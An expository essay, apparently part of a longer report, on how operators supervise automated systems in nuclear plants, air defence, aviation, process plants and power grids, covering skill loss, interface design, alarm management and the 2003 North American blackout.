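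Jamieson and Skraaning favour task complexity as the explanation. They believe that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that results from simple tasks therefore do not carry over to complex ones. But their experiment had no simple task for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of complexity from the other differences between nuclear crews and students. Complexity also makes the degree of automation hard to measure. When Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed six realistic scenarios from 1998, counting how often and how long automatic devices had been active, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios from less to more automated.

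Wickens and colleagues blame the design of the 2020 experiment. A valve in the plant failed, while the aid kept working. A more capable aid that still works should help a crew deal with a broken valve, or at least do no harm. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to switch the aid off or let it suggest a wrong step. Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that too narrow a definition of automation failure limits what a theory can explain, and they used three aviation safety events to challenge it. They have a point, since operators face many kinds of failure, but a crew that handles a plant fault with a working aid has not shown that it could manage without one.

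The finding that situation awareness improved with automation is open to a separate objection. The researchers asked operators how important various measurements were, not what the current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The improvement was also only just significant (p = 0.05). By contrast, operators reported more of the difficulties that come from being out of the loop as automation increased, and this result was more clearly significant. Wickens and colleagues think the operators' own ratings deserved more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them.

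The experiment was also small, with only eight crews. Suppose that six of the eight handle a failure more slowly with the most automated version than by hand. If automation made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least that unfavourable to automation about one time in seven, so the researchers could not call the effect significant. The experiment could easily miss a real loss of moderate size. The disputed questionnaire might explain why measured situation awareness rose, but the small sample does not.

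The nuclear results are therefore only weak evidence that licensed crews lose none of their ability to step in. It is still unknown how the same crews would do if the aid failed after months of reliable service, which is the situation Bainbridge had in mind.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. Since the early 1980s, its software has made part of the decision to attack a target. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that crews in both Gulf wars used the Patriot against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It did well against the missiles but also attacked friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 war. The system builds up a record, called a track, of each moving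 object, and the report attributes these attacks to the software putting the tracks of friendly aircraft in the wrong category.

The operators could choose between semi-automatic and automatic modes. Hawley and colleagues describe switching to automatic for a missile attack as handing control to the computer. The operators then supervised the engagement and could guard against a mistake only by noticing it and intervening.

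The Army relied on automation partly because targets approached so fast, but that speed also limited the time operators had to check the software's classifications. To stop a wrong attack, an operator had to doubt the classification, find evidence against it and act before the missile launched. Automation bias makes this harder, because people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to information that contradicts them.

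The case illustrates Bainbridge's point about monitoring better than her point about lost skill. The immediate error was in the software's analysis, and it is much less certain that operators with more practice would have caught it in time. Leaving the firing to a person, as Hancock recommends for pilots, might not have helped either, because someone who has only the software's classification to go on may approve the same mistake.

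Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to treat supervising automation as a different job from operating a weapon by hand, and to change selection, training and equipment accordingly. They proposed training operators first to monitor and intervene, then to learn from experience and instruct the computer, and finally to plan. This training would extend over a whole career, with periods of real work after each step. They also warned designers against giving operators leftover tasks that do not fit together. People with such a job have trouble forming a mental model of how the system turns their actions into results, and without one they are unlikely to intervene well.

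### Practice, and what AI may change

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A grid company could, for example, have each operator solve one minor overload a week without seeing the software's proposal, then compare the two solutions. This reduces efficiency somewhat, and it is only safe with problems that leave time to correct a mistake.

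Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

How much practice can achieve also depends on the time budget, which runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the last moment when action helps. If a process can safely continue for several minutes, the operator may be able to work out what is wrong. With less time, thoroughly rehearsed responses can keep the process stable while the operator thinks. If a failure does its damage within seconds, practice will not help, and the plant needs reliable automatic protection. Bainbridge thought companies should not build a plant if they could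 not provide such protection and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Reliable automation makes training more expensive, because operators who rarely have to intervene get little practice at work. The company has to pay for separate practice, and that expense becomes harder to justify as the automation improves and operators need the skill less often.

Software that gives advice threatens operators' knowledge more than their manual skill. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. Her argument would apply to an AI tool that diagnoses faults and proposes remedies, even if the operator still carried out every action.

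Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the Brittleness Problem*, argues that as aircraft and flight operations have become more complex, airline crews have become less able to adapt to that complexity, and that the growing distance between crews and their aircraft now limits safety. Mohrmann counts automation bias and complacency among the main barriers to further improvement and expects that working with opaque AI systems could make both worse.

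This is a warning about where aviation is heading, and it does not measure how much skill professionals lose by using AI. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same people without the software, before and after some months of using it. Testing them with the software would not be enough, because their results can improve while their own ability declines.

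## Who should interpret the situation, the operator or the machine?

Choosing an action requires first working out what is happening, and interfaces differ in how much of that work they leave to the operator. The table compares five kinds of interface, using the example of the power line that carries 900 of its permitted 1,000 megawatts.

| What the interface shows | On the overloaded line | What the operator can still check |
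|---|---|---|
| Raw values | "900 MW" and the position of each breaker | Everything, given enough time and knowledge |
| Values with physical limits and relations | 900 against a limit of 1,000, the rising trend, and the flows into and out of the substation | Whether the readings agree with each other, and what is causing the rise |
| A diagnosis | "Wind is raising the flow; limit in 20 minutes" | The diagnosis, if the readings behind it are on the same screen |
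| One recommendation | "Switch the breakers" | The recommendation, but only after working back to the diagnosis and the goal behind it |
| Several options with evidence for and against | Switching is free but leaves the town on one line; the power stations cost money and need an order by minute 8 | The evidence and how much weight it deserves, though missing options and missing evidence are hard to notice |

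Listing options takes more computing than recommending one, but it leaves the conclusion to the operator.

Raw values leave the operator the most independence, but they may not be enough to reach a judgement. Ice on aircraft is a good example. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a planned system that would measure how ice changes an aircraft's performance and control, and inform the pilot. In their survey of regional airline pilots, 93 per cent of the 386 who replied said that they detect ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see the tail, and the thickness of the ice is a poor guide to how the aircraft will handle. (Only about 6 per cent of the 6,407 questionnaires came back, so the percentage may not hold for pilots in general.)

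In 1994 an airliner rolled out of control in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana. Its flight recorder stored 96 measurements, which helped investigators find the cause, but the crew had no access to them during the flight. Showing the pilots all 96 would hardly have solved the problem, since the investigators had to analyze them carefully to make sense of them.

### Ecological interface design

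Ecological interface design gives operators more help than raw values do, without drawing the conclusion for them. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) is mainly concerned with events that neither operators nor designers foresaw. Operators handle frequent events from experience, and designers provide procedures or automatic controls for the rare events they anticipate. When an event is unanticipated, operators have to improvise. Designers often choose a set of faults and work out what information each one requires, but this method cannot cover faults outside the set.

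Vicente and Rasmussen start from constraints, the relations that hold when a plant is working properly. For example, water that enters a tank must either stay there or leave through the outlet. A fault breaks at least one constraint, even if no one anticipated the fault. If the display shows the constraints, the operator can see that one no longer holds.

The designer decides what to display by describing a process plant at five levels: its purpose, the flows of mass and energy through it, its basic functions, its equipment and connections, and the appearance and location of the parts. The level above explains why something matters, and the level below explains how the plant achieves it. Conventional displays mostly show the equipment.

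Much of the early research used DURESS, a simulated plant in which the operator supplies water to two reservoirs and heats it. A conventional display shows a diagram of the pumps, valves and heaters with their readings. The ecological display also shows the balance of water and energy in each reservoir. One bar represents inflow, another represents outflow, and a line joins their ends. If the line slopes, the water level should be changing.

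Suppose the display shows 10 litres a second flowing into the reservoir and 6 flowing out. The volume should grow by 4 litres a second, so if the level stays the same, either the reservoir is leaking 4 litres a second or a sensor is wrong. The energy balance can help the operator tell which. If the inflow meter reads too high, less cold water is entering than the display shows, so the heater will warm the reservoir faster than expected. The operator can work this out without a program that recognises the fault.

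Vicente's experiment in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* compared a display of the DURESS equipment with one that added these functional relations. Novices and experts in thermal hydraulics watched the plant in normal, faulty and random states, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled its state. The recall test drew on research into how expertise affects memory. Vicente and Rasmussen regarded their first experimental results as preliminary support for the approach.

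*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a more realistic test. Six licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant of the type they normally operated. The test compared three sets of displays for the turbine side of the plant: computer versions of the original wall panels, an improved version with extra graphics and small trend curves, and ecological displays.

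Written procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios. The researchers scored the periods before and after the first alarm separately, because operators first have to notice a problem and then deal with it. Specialists had listed in advance what counted as good performance, and an expert watched each turbine operator and awarded up to three points for each item.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only when operators were monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. This fits the idea that a broken relation reveals an unforeseen fault. But the researchers had expected the displays to help with problem solving too, and they showed no such advantage after the alarm sounded, even for unforeseen faults. With six turbine operators, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Noticing a fault before the alarm is still valuable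 because it gives operators more time to respond.

An ecological display also needs the right sensors, and its designers must know which relations matter. In a substation, the power flowing in must nearly equal the power flowing out. If the incoming lines add up to 860 megawatts and the only outgoing line reads 900, the operator can tell that a measurement is wrong. But a balance like this would not show the operator that a repair crew is beside the town's line.

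### A diagnosis or a command?

A status display shows the operator a diagnosis, while a command display shows the action to take, so the operator doesn't have to work it out from the diagnosis. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two for aircraft icing. Ice can cause either the wing or the tailplane to stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose after a wing stall and pulls back after a tailplane stall.

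Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. Nine pilots had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing how to respond, and nine had neither. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so all the pilots had some evidence of their own. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

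Both displays helped pilots when accurate, but pilots were worse off with an inaccurate display than with none. Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report the stall rates for the two displays combined.

| Information the pilots received | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
| Incorrect | 89% |

If these rates apply to all approaches, a display that is right 70 per cent of the time results in stalls on 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 39 per cent of approaches, which is worse than having no display. The display would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even. That threshold could be higher, because pilots may check a more reliable display less often and so miss more of its errors.

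Incorrect information did more harm when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Commands may do more harm because they are harder to check than diagnoses. A pilot whose display indicates tailplane ice can consider whether the shaking fits, while a pilot told to pull back must first infer that the command is based on a diagnosis of tailplane ice. But a status display is an interpretation too, and the pilots who had one also did worse when it was wrong.

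Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command may be better when a pilot has to react immediately, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be very dangerous. Their case for commands in emergencies seems weak at 70 per cent reliability, because the pilot has no time to catch the wrong ones.

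### What a recommendation does to the search for alternatives

Planning a route around a storm leaves more time for checking. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which bad weather blocked the planned route. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program.

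In the first version, pilots sketched routes on a map and the program calculated fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the third, the program suggested a route as soon as the case began, though pilots could still use all the other tools.

| Out of ten pilots in each group | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
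|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: explored routes both north and south of the storm in detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: explored more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the program's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case all 30 pilots went north, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed farther from the storm. They had to choose the route leg by leg, and at one point they enlarged the map to decide whether to turn towards the destination. They could then see how close that leg passed to the forecast storm, and many began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Eighteen of the other 20 pilots looked at the program's complete route on the national map and found it acceptable.

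Both routes were reasonable, so the narrower search did no harm here. The researchers had not foreseen the difference; they had themselves overlooked the forecast's uncertainty when they designed the case.

In the second case the program's suggestion improved the result. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the winds and so did not know about the headwind on the southern route.

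The third case exposed a weakness in the program, which treated the forecast as certain and recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow together. The pilots who saw this suggestion at the start explored more alternatives than the others, but four of the ten still accepted it. Several had worked out a western route and rejected it only because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the eastern route without examining its risks in the same way. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

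Pilots in this case therefore still looked at alternatives, and the suggestion gave them a route to fall back on when they found a fault in another. Layton and colleagues argue that the term "overreliance" explains too little because it does not identify which features of the design led pilots to overlook the uncertainty.

They also write that the design induced 40 per cent of the pilots to choose a poor plan, which overstates the evidence. One of the ten pilots who received no suggestions chose the same route, so the two groups differ by three pilots. If the program had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two groups of ten about three times in ten. The experiment also doesn't show that the early timing was to blame, since three pilots in the group that had to ask for suggestions accepted the poor route too. The evidence from the first case is much stronger.

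The fourth case had no clearly right answer. Going north of the storm saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route. The program suggested the northern one, and a pilot who simply accepted that suggestion would also have accepted the program's balance between fuel and safety margin.

### Does it help to show what the machine is doing?

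*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways an interface can support the operator's thinking. The interface can show operators what the automation is doing, why, and how far they can rely on it, which is called automation transparency. It can also let operators explore a problem, require them to contribute to the solution, and make them aware of patterns and biases in their own decisions.

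An operator may need more than the reason for a recommendation to judge it. The pilots who received the automatic suggestion knew that the program had searched for a route without turbulence or rain. This explanation was accurate, but it omitted the program's assumption that the forecast was correct. The pilots needed to know about that assumption to judge the eastern route.

The operator also needs to see the doubtful assumption next to the recommendation it affects, since the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed errors even on pages they had opened. For the overloaded line, the display could note that the software has no information about work on the town's remaining line.

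Operators might also know better when to check carefully if they could see how reliable the system is at the moment. Bragg and colleagues included a continuously updated reliability display in their design for the cockpit, but still listed preventing pilots from over-relying on the system as a task for future research.

People who receive only a machine's verdict may see no way to check it except by redoing the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which four groups of three people from psychology and computer science supervised an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check the points awarded for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They had the answers and a sample solution, but many ended up checking every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

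Participants preferred to learn where the AI was strong or weak and to concentrate on doubtful cases. They also wanted more insight into how it reached its decisions. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas but did not measure whether such insight would help people catch more errors. Grading also lacks the time pressure of a control room, where an operator may not be able to check everything even once.

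### Options with evidence for and against

After their experiment, Layton and colleagues proposed that the program show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a broader approach called "evaluative AI". The machine provides evidence for and against several possible answers, instead of recommending one for the person to accept or reject. The person can also propose an answer and ask for the evidence on it.

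The grid tool GridOptions uses this approach. In a review of existing systems, Leyli-abadi and colleagues claim that the approach uses the operator's expertise and reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the machine, but they give no measurements to support this.

The approach does address one problem in the third flight-planning case. Pilots rejected the western route because of turbulence but examined the eastern route less critically. A list of drawbacks for both might have prompted a fairer comparison. But the program could not have listed the danger of a wrong forecast, because it did not take that danger into account. The eastern route would have appeared with a short list of drawbacks, which might have made it look even better.

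Layton and colleagues also warned that people may fixate on the alternatives a computer offers and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is poor. Letting operators add their own options would help if they can think of any. Comparing several options also takes longer than approving one, and although the operator of the overloaded line may have time for it, a pilot in a stall does not.

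For the overloaded line, the software could list dependence on a single line as a drawback of switching. This might remind the operator of the repair crew, which a bare instruction to switch the breakers would not. To find out whether operators make that connection, researchers would have to include cases in which the software's evidence is incomplete or wrong, as Sarter and Schroeder did with their icing displays.

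## What must the operator be told, and how early?

Whether an operator has time to weigh options and evidence depends on when the first warning arrives. The operator can prevent the harm only if

time available > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to execute.

The time available runs from the warning to the harm. The time to execute includes the wait for the remedy to take effect. The time budget is the time available minus the time to execute.

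Process engineers make much the same comparison. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by how fast the measurement is changing. For the overloaded line, an alarm at 900 megawatts leaves (1,000 − 900) / 5 = 20 minutes.

Suppose the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to find the cause and two to choose a remedy, which makes seven minutes. The total is 19 minutes with the 12 for the power stations, or nine with the two for switching.

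| Warning | Time available | Margin with the power stations | Margin with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 950 MW | 10 minutes | 9 minutes too late | 1 minute |
| Alarm at 900 MW | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| Forecast warning at 825 MW | 35 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

The earlier warning gives the operator more time, but the operator still needs seven minutes to notice, understand and choose, and the power stations still need 12 to respond. To shorten those times, the TSO would need other measures, such as a more noticeable signal, a display that shows where the extra flow comes from, or power stations that respond faster. An early warning may even make the diagnosis take longer, because at 825 megawatts the rise could still be an ordinary fluctuation.

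*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) points out that some remedies have to begin much earlier still. An operator who may need a power station that is not running has to order it to start hours ahead, long before any line is near its limit, so only a forecast can warn the operator in time.

In some processes, no sensible alarm setting gives the operator enough time to respond. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in part of a petrochemical plant. In one, a loss of cooling heated the gas leaving a compressor from its normal 62°C past the alarm setting of 80°C to the design limit of 120°C. They compared the time available with the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide, recommends as the minimum for responding to a safety alarm. All three faults left the operator far less time, so the engineers could not count the alarms as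 safety protection. A lower setting would gain some time, but an alarm at 65°C might go off just because the weather was warm.

Even when there is enough time, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, limits how much protection a company may claim from an alarm. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and the operator's response together count as a low-integrity safeguard if they reduce the risk by a factor of up to ten, for example from one expected accident in 100 years to one in 1,000. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems, and the claim covers the whole chain from the sensor through the operator to the valve.

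### What deserves an alarm?

An alarm should tell the operator that something is wrong and that he or she has to act. The international standard IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". EEMUA 191's definition doesn't mention a response, but HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time for it. By this test, a "pump stopped" message is not an alarm if someone stopped the pump on purpose.

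Many control rooms fail the test because alarms have become easy to add. According to ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), each alarm took up panel space and engineering time until the 1970s, so someone had to justify it. Engineers can now add one with a click. To reverse this, companies carry out what the standards call rationalisation, in which engineers and operators go through the alarms one by one and record the cause, consequence, response and time available for each.

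An alarm's priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond, so a moderate problem that needs an answer in two minutes may outrank a worse one that can wait an hour. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high, because if half of them are high, operators can't use priority to decide which to handle first.

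Some alarms are nuisances, such as a "chattering" alarm that switches on and off repeatedly because a measurement hovers around the alarm setting. Engineers can prevent this with a deadband, a margin by which the value must fall back before the alarm resets. The operator can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, and designers can suppress alarms automatically, for instance when a unit is shut down and low pressure is normal. Each of these moves some of the work of interpreting alarms from the operator to the software, so a suppression rule that wrongly treats a unit as shut down will hide a real fault.

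The table lists the main benchmarks from *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The guide draws on EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate for each operator's console | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Highest rate | No more than 10 in 10 minutes |
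| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA-18.2) or 10 (EEMUA 191) |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target for the average rate assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. The target for the highest rate, ten alarms in ten minutes, leaves only one minute for each. An operator can perhaps read and sort the alarms in that time, but cannot respond fully to each.

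These benchmarks are for large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. A grid company would have to, because one fault on its network can set off dozens of alarms at once. The EEMUA figures come from the guide's third edition, but a fourth has since appeared with updated terminology and new material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

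There is little evidence that meeting the targets prevents accidents. ABB reports that a gas plant in Egypt cut its alarms from 400 to 8 per ten minutes, and its shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. But ABB sells this kind of work, and before-and-after figures from one plant are not enough to tell how much of the drop in shutdowns came from the alarm changes.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The HSE's investigation report traces it to a lightning storm that had upset the plant about five hours earlier. A vessel's outlet valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in, filled the vessel and escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipework of the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons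 leaked out and caught fire.

In the last 11 minutes the two operators faced 275 alarms. That is 250 every ten minutes, 25 times the highest rate in the benchmarks. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about five seconds per alarm.

Earlier alarms would not have solved this problem. The upset had gone on for hours, yet the operators could not complete the diagnosis. Liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving, but no display showed both facts together. The HSE criticised the number of alarms and their poor prioritisation, and recommended displays that give an overview of the process, with mass balances where appropriate. Two years earlier, Vicente and Rasmussen had proposed displaying the same kind of relation.

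An experiment by Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, suggests that the speed of an alarm flood matters more than the share of irrelevant alarms in it. Participants had to pick out target alarms, which made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total, while new alarms appeared every one, four or eight seconds. Speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. The alarms at Milford Haven came at a rate between one every second and one every four seconds.

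Stanton concludes that engineers should define and present alarms better instead of blocking them once they have gone off, since blocking deprives operators of information. The warning about blocking is reasonable, but the participants only had to find the targets. An operator also has to work out what each alarm means and act on it, and irrelevant alarms may take up more time in those steps.

### Why most alarms from an accurate detector can be false

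Suppose a detector checks a process for a dangerous event that is present in 0.1 per cent of checks. It catches 99 per cent of the events and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the checks without one. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve an event, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is true is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent.

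The detector is accurate, but most of its alarms are false because it has about a thousand chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to catch an event. Even if it caught every event, only 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be true. To make half of them true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The alarm-rate benchmarks would not reveal the problem. At one check a minute, 100,000 checks take about 69 days, so the operator receives about 16 alarms a day, far below the 144 that the average target allows. But ten such detectors would exceed the target on their own, and a large plant has many more than ten alarms.

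Warning operators earlier tends to increase false alarms, because longer-range forecasts are worse at distinguishing a developing fault from normal variation. Engineers who want to keep catching 99 per cent of events at longer range have to accept that increase.

### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

People notice when alarms are often false and respond to fewer of them. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones. When 75 per cent are true, someone who always responds is right 75 per cent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 per cent is right in only 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63 per cent of cases. With the detector above, matching would mean ignoring ten alarms in eleven and therefore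 missing most of the real events.

A control room operator can usually check an alarm against other readings, and ignoring a real alarm does far more harm there than in a laboratory. The matching may therefore be weaker in practice, but checking uses some of the operator's available time.

Misses affect people differently from false alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it is silent. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave students a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an automated aid for the monitoring. Misses made the students rely less on the aid's silence, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more.

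This is a good argument against setting an alarm to go off at the slightest suspicion. But misses are no less serious than false alarms in a plant, where a single miss can be catastrophic. Akintoye and Harrow describe the British oil depot at Buncefield, where a level sensor on a fuel tank failed in 2005 and the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent safety switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. In the North American blackout of 2003, grid operators likewise kept relying on alarm software that had stopped working. An operator needs to know when the alarm system itself has failed, because otherwise its silence seems to mean that nothing is wrong.

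A likelihood alarm indicates how probable an event is, not only whether a threshold has been crossed. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988 with participants who were steering a tracking display while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The alarm conveyed the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. It could improve how participants divided their attention between the tasks, and they used the information in their decisions. This did not necessarily increase the demands on their attention.

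The likelihood reported to the operator has to take account of the circumstances. If a storm raises the chance of an event from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the chance that an alarm from the same detector is true rises from about 9 to about 84 per cent. An operator might guess that alarms deserve more attention in a storm, but is unlikely to guess how much more.

### Warnings about the automation itself

When software runs the process, the operator also needs to know when the software is about to reach the limit of what it can handle. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) turned this into a competition for automated agents, programs that ran a simulated grid by switching lines, rearranging substations and changing the output of power stations. An agent was supposed to alert the operator in advance when it had low confidence in its actions, and to identify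 which of three areas was in danger.

The organisers tested the agents on 24 week-long scenarios. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a heavily used line. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for instance 15 minutes, disconnected automatically and could start a cascade. The scenario ended in failure if any customers lost power.

To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" of at most three points, representing the operator's limited attention. Each alarm used one point, and the agent regained 1.5 points per day without alarms. An agent with less than one point could not send an alarm, however dangerous the situation. This rule makes sense as a training incentive but would be odd in a real control room.

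The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

| What happened | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No failure | 100 |
| Failure, with an alarm 35 minutes ahead for the right area | 100 |
| Failure, with an alarm 35 minutes ahead for the wrong area | 67 |
| Failure, with a valid alarm earlier or later than 35 minutes ahead | Less, falling to zero at 10 and 60 minutes |
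| Failure without a valid alarm | −200 |

The organisers chose 35 minutes so that an operator could study the situation before deciding. They considered a warning ten minutes ahead too late for that, and one an hour ahead too early to be selective. Their printed formula lowers the score in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, but their listed results fit the square of that distance, which is more lenient. For example, an alarm 45 minutes ahead for the wrong area would earn 40 points under the printed formula, but is listed as earning 56.

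The two best agents each completed 16 scenarios and failed in eight. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its failures, and the runner-up before four. Most of the other alarms came too late, often after the opponent had disconnected an important line. Judging by the listed scores, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right area, so an operator would usually have started the diagnosis in the wrong area.

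False alarms were also common, at least from the operator's point of view. The winning agent sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the 132 or so days it kept the grid running, and announced five failures in time. Some of the remaining alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then overcame, but the operator would still have had to look into them.

Marot and colleagues then tested how hard it is to write good alarm rules. Their simple rule sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. They combined it with two agents, one that did nothing and one that searched for remedies by simulation. An improved version of the rule also simulated the loss of further lines.

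| Failures with a valid alarm, out of 24 | Simple rule | Improved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that did nothing | 14 | 21 |
| Agent that searched for remedies | 10 | 13 |

The failures of the more capable agent were harder to predict. It resolved many of the overloads that triggered the rule, so those alarms used up the attention budget unnecessarily, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. Bainbridge's argument applies here too, and the operator might also have to take over a grid in an unfamiliar layout. In one scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm more than an hour before the failure, ran out of attention budget, and then made a long series of changes that took the network far from its normal layout.

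No operator took part in the competition, so its results show how often agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a person could take over successfully in 35 minutes.

A year later, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues wrote in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (2022) that agents still determined their confidence mainly by fixed rules and that even the best failed in over 30 per cent of the test scenarios. In 2025 Leyli-abadi and colleagues still presented advance alarms as a way to keep grid operators from falling out of the loop. The competition results describe the agents of 2021, and newer ones may predict their failures better. To find out whether better predictions help operators, a TSO would have to put its operators in a simulator, have the agent hand over a grid it has already rearranged, and time how long they take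 to understand it.

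## Why could operators not stop the blackouts of 2003 and 2025?

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent the largest blackout in North American history, but they did not know anything was wrong for most of that hour and detected the problem too late. On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had already spent half an hour dealing with an unstable grid when large power plants began to disconnect. The Iberian Peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the European grid 22 seconds later, which was too little time for any person to act.

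### How FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It began at FirstEnergy, a grid company serving Cleveland and Akron. A separate organisation, MISO, monitored FirstEnergy and other companies as their reliability coordinator. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from interviews, computer data and recorded telephone calls.

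Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. The server running it failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over all its programs, including the stalled one. Thirteen minutes later the backup failed too. Both servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, but the operators got no message. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08, but the alarm program was still frozen. The server's diagnostics showed every program running, so the staff assumed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

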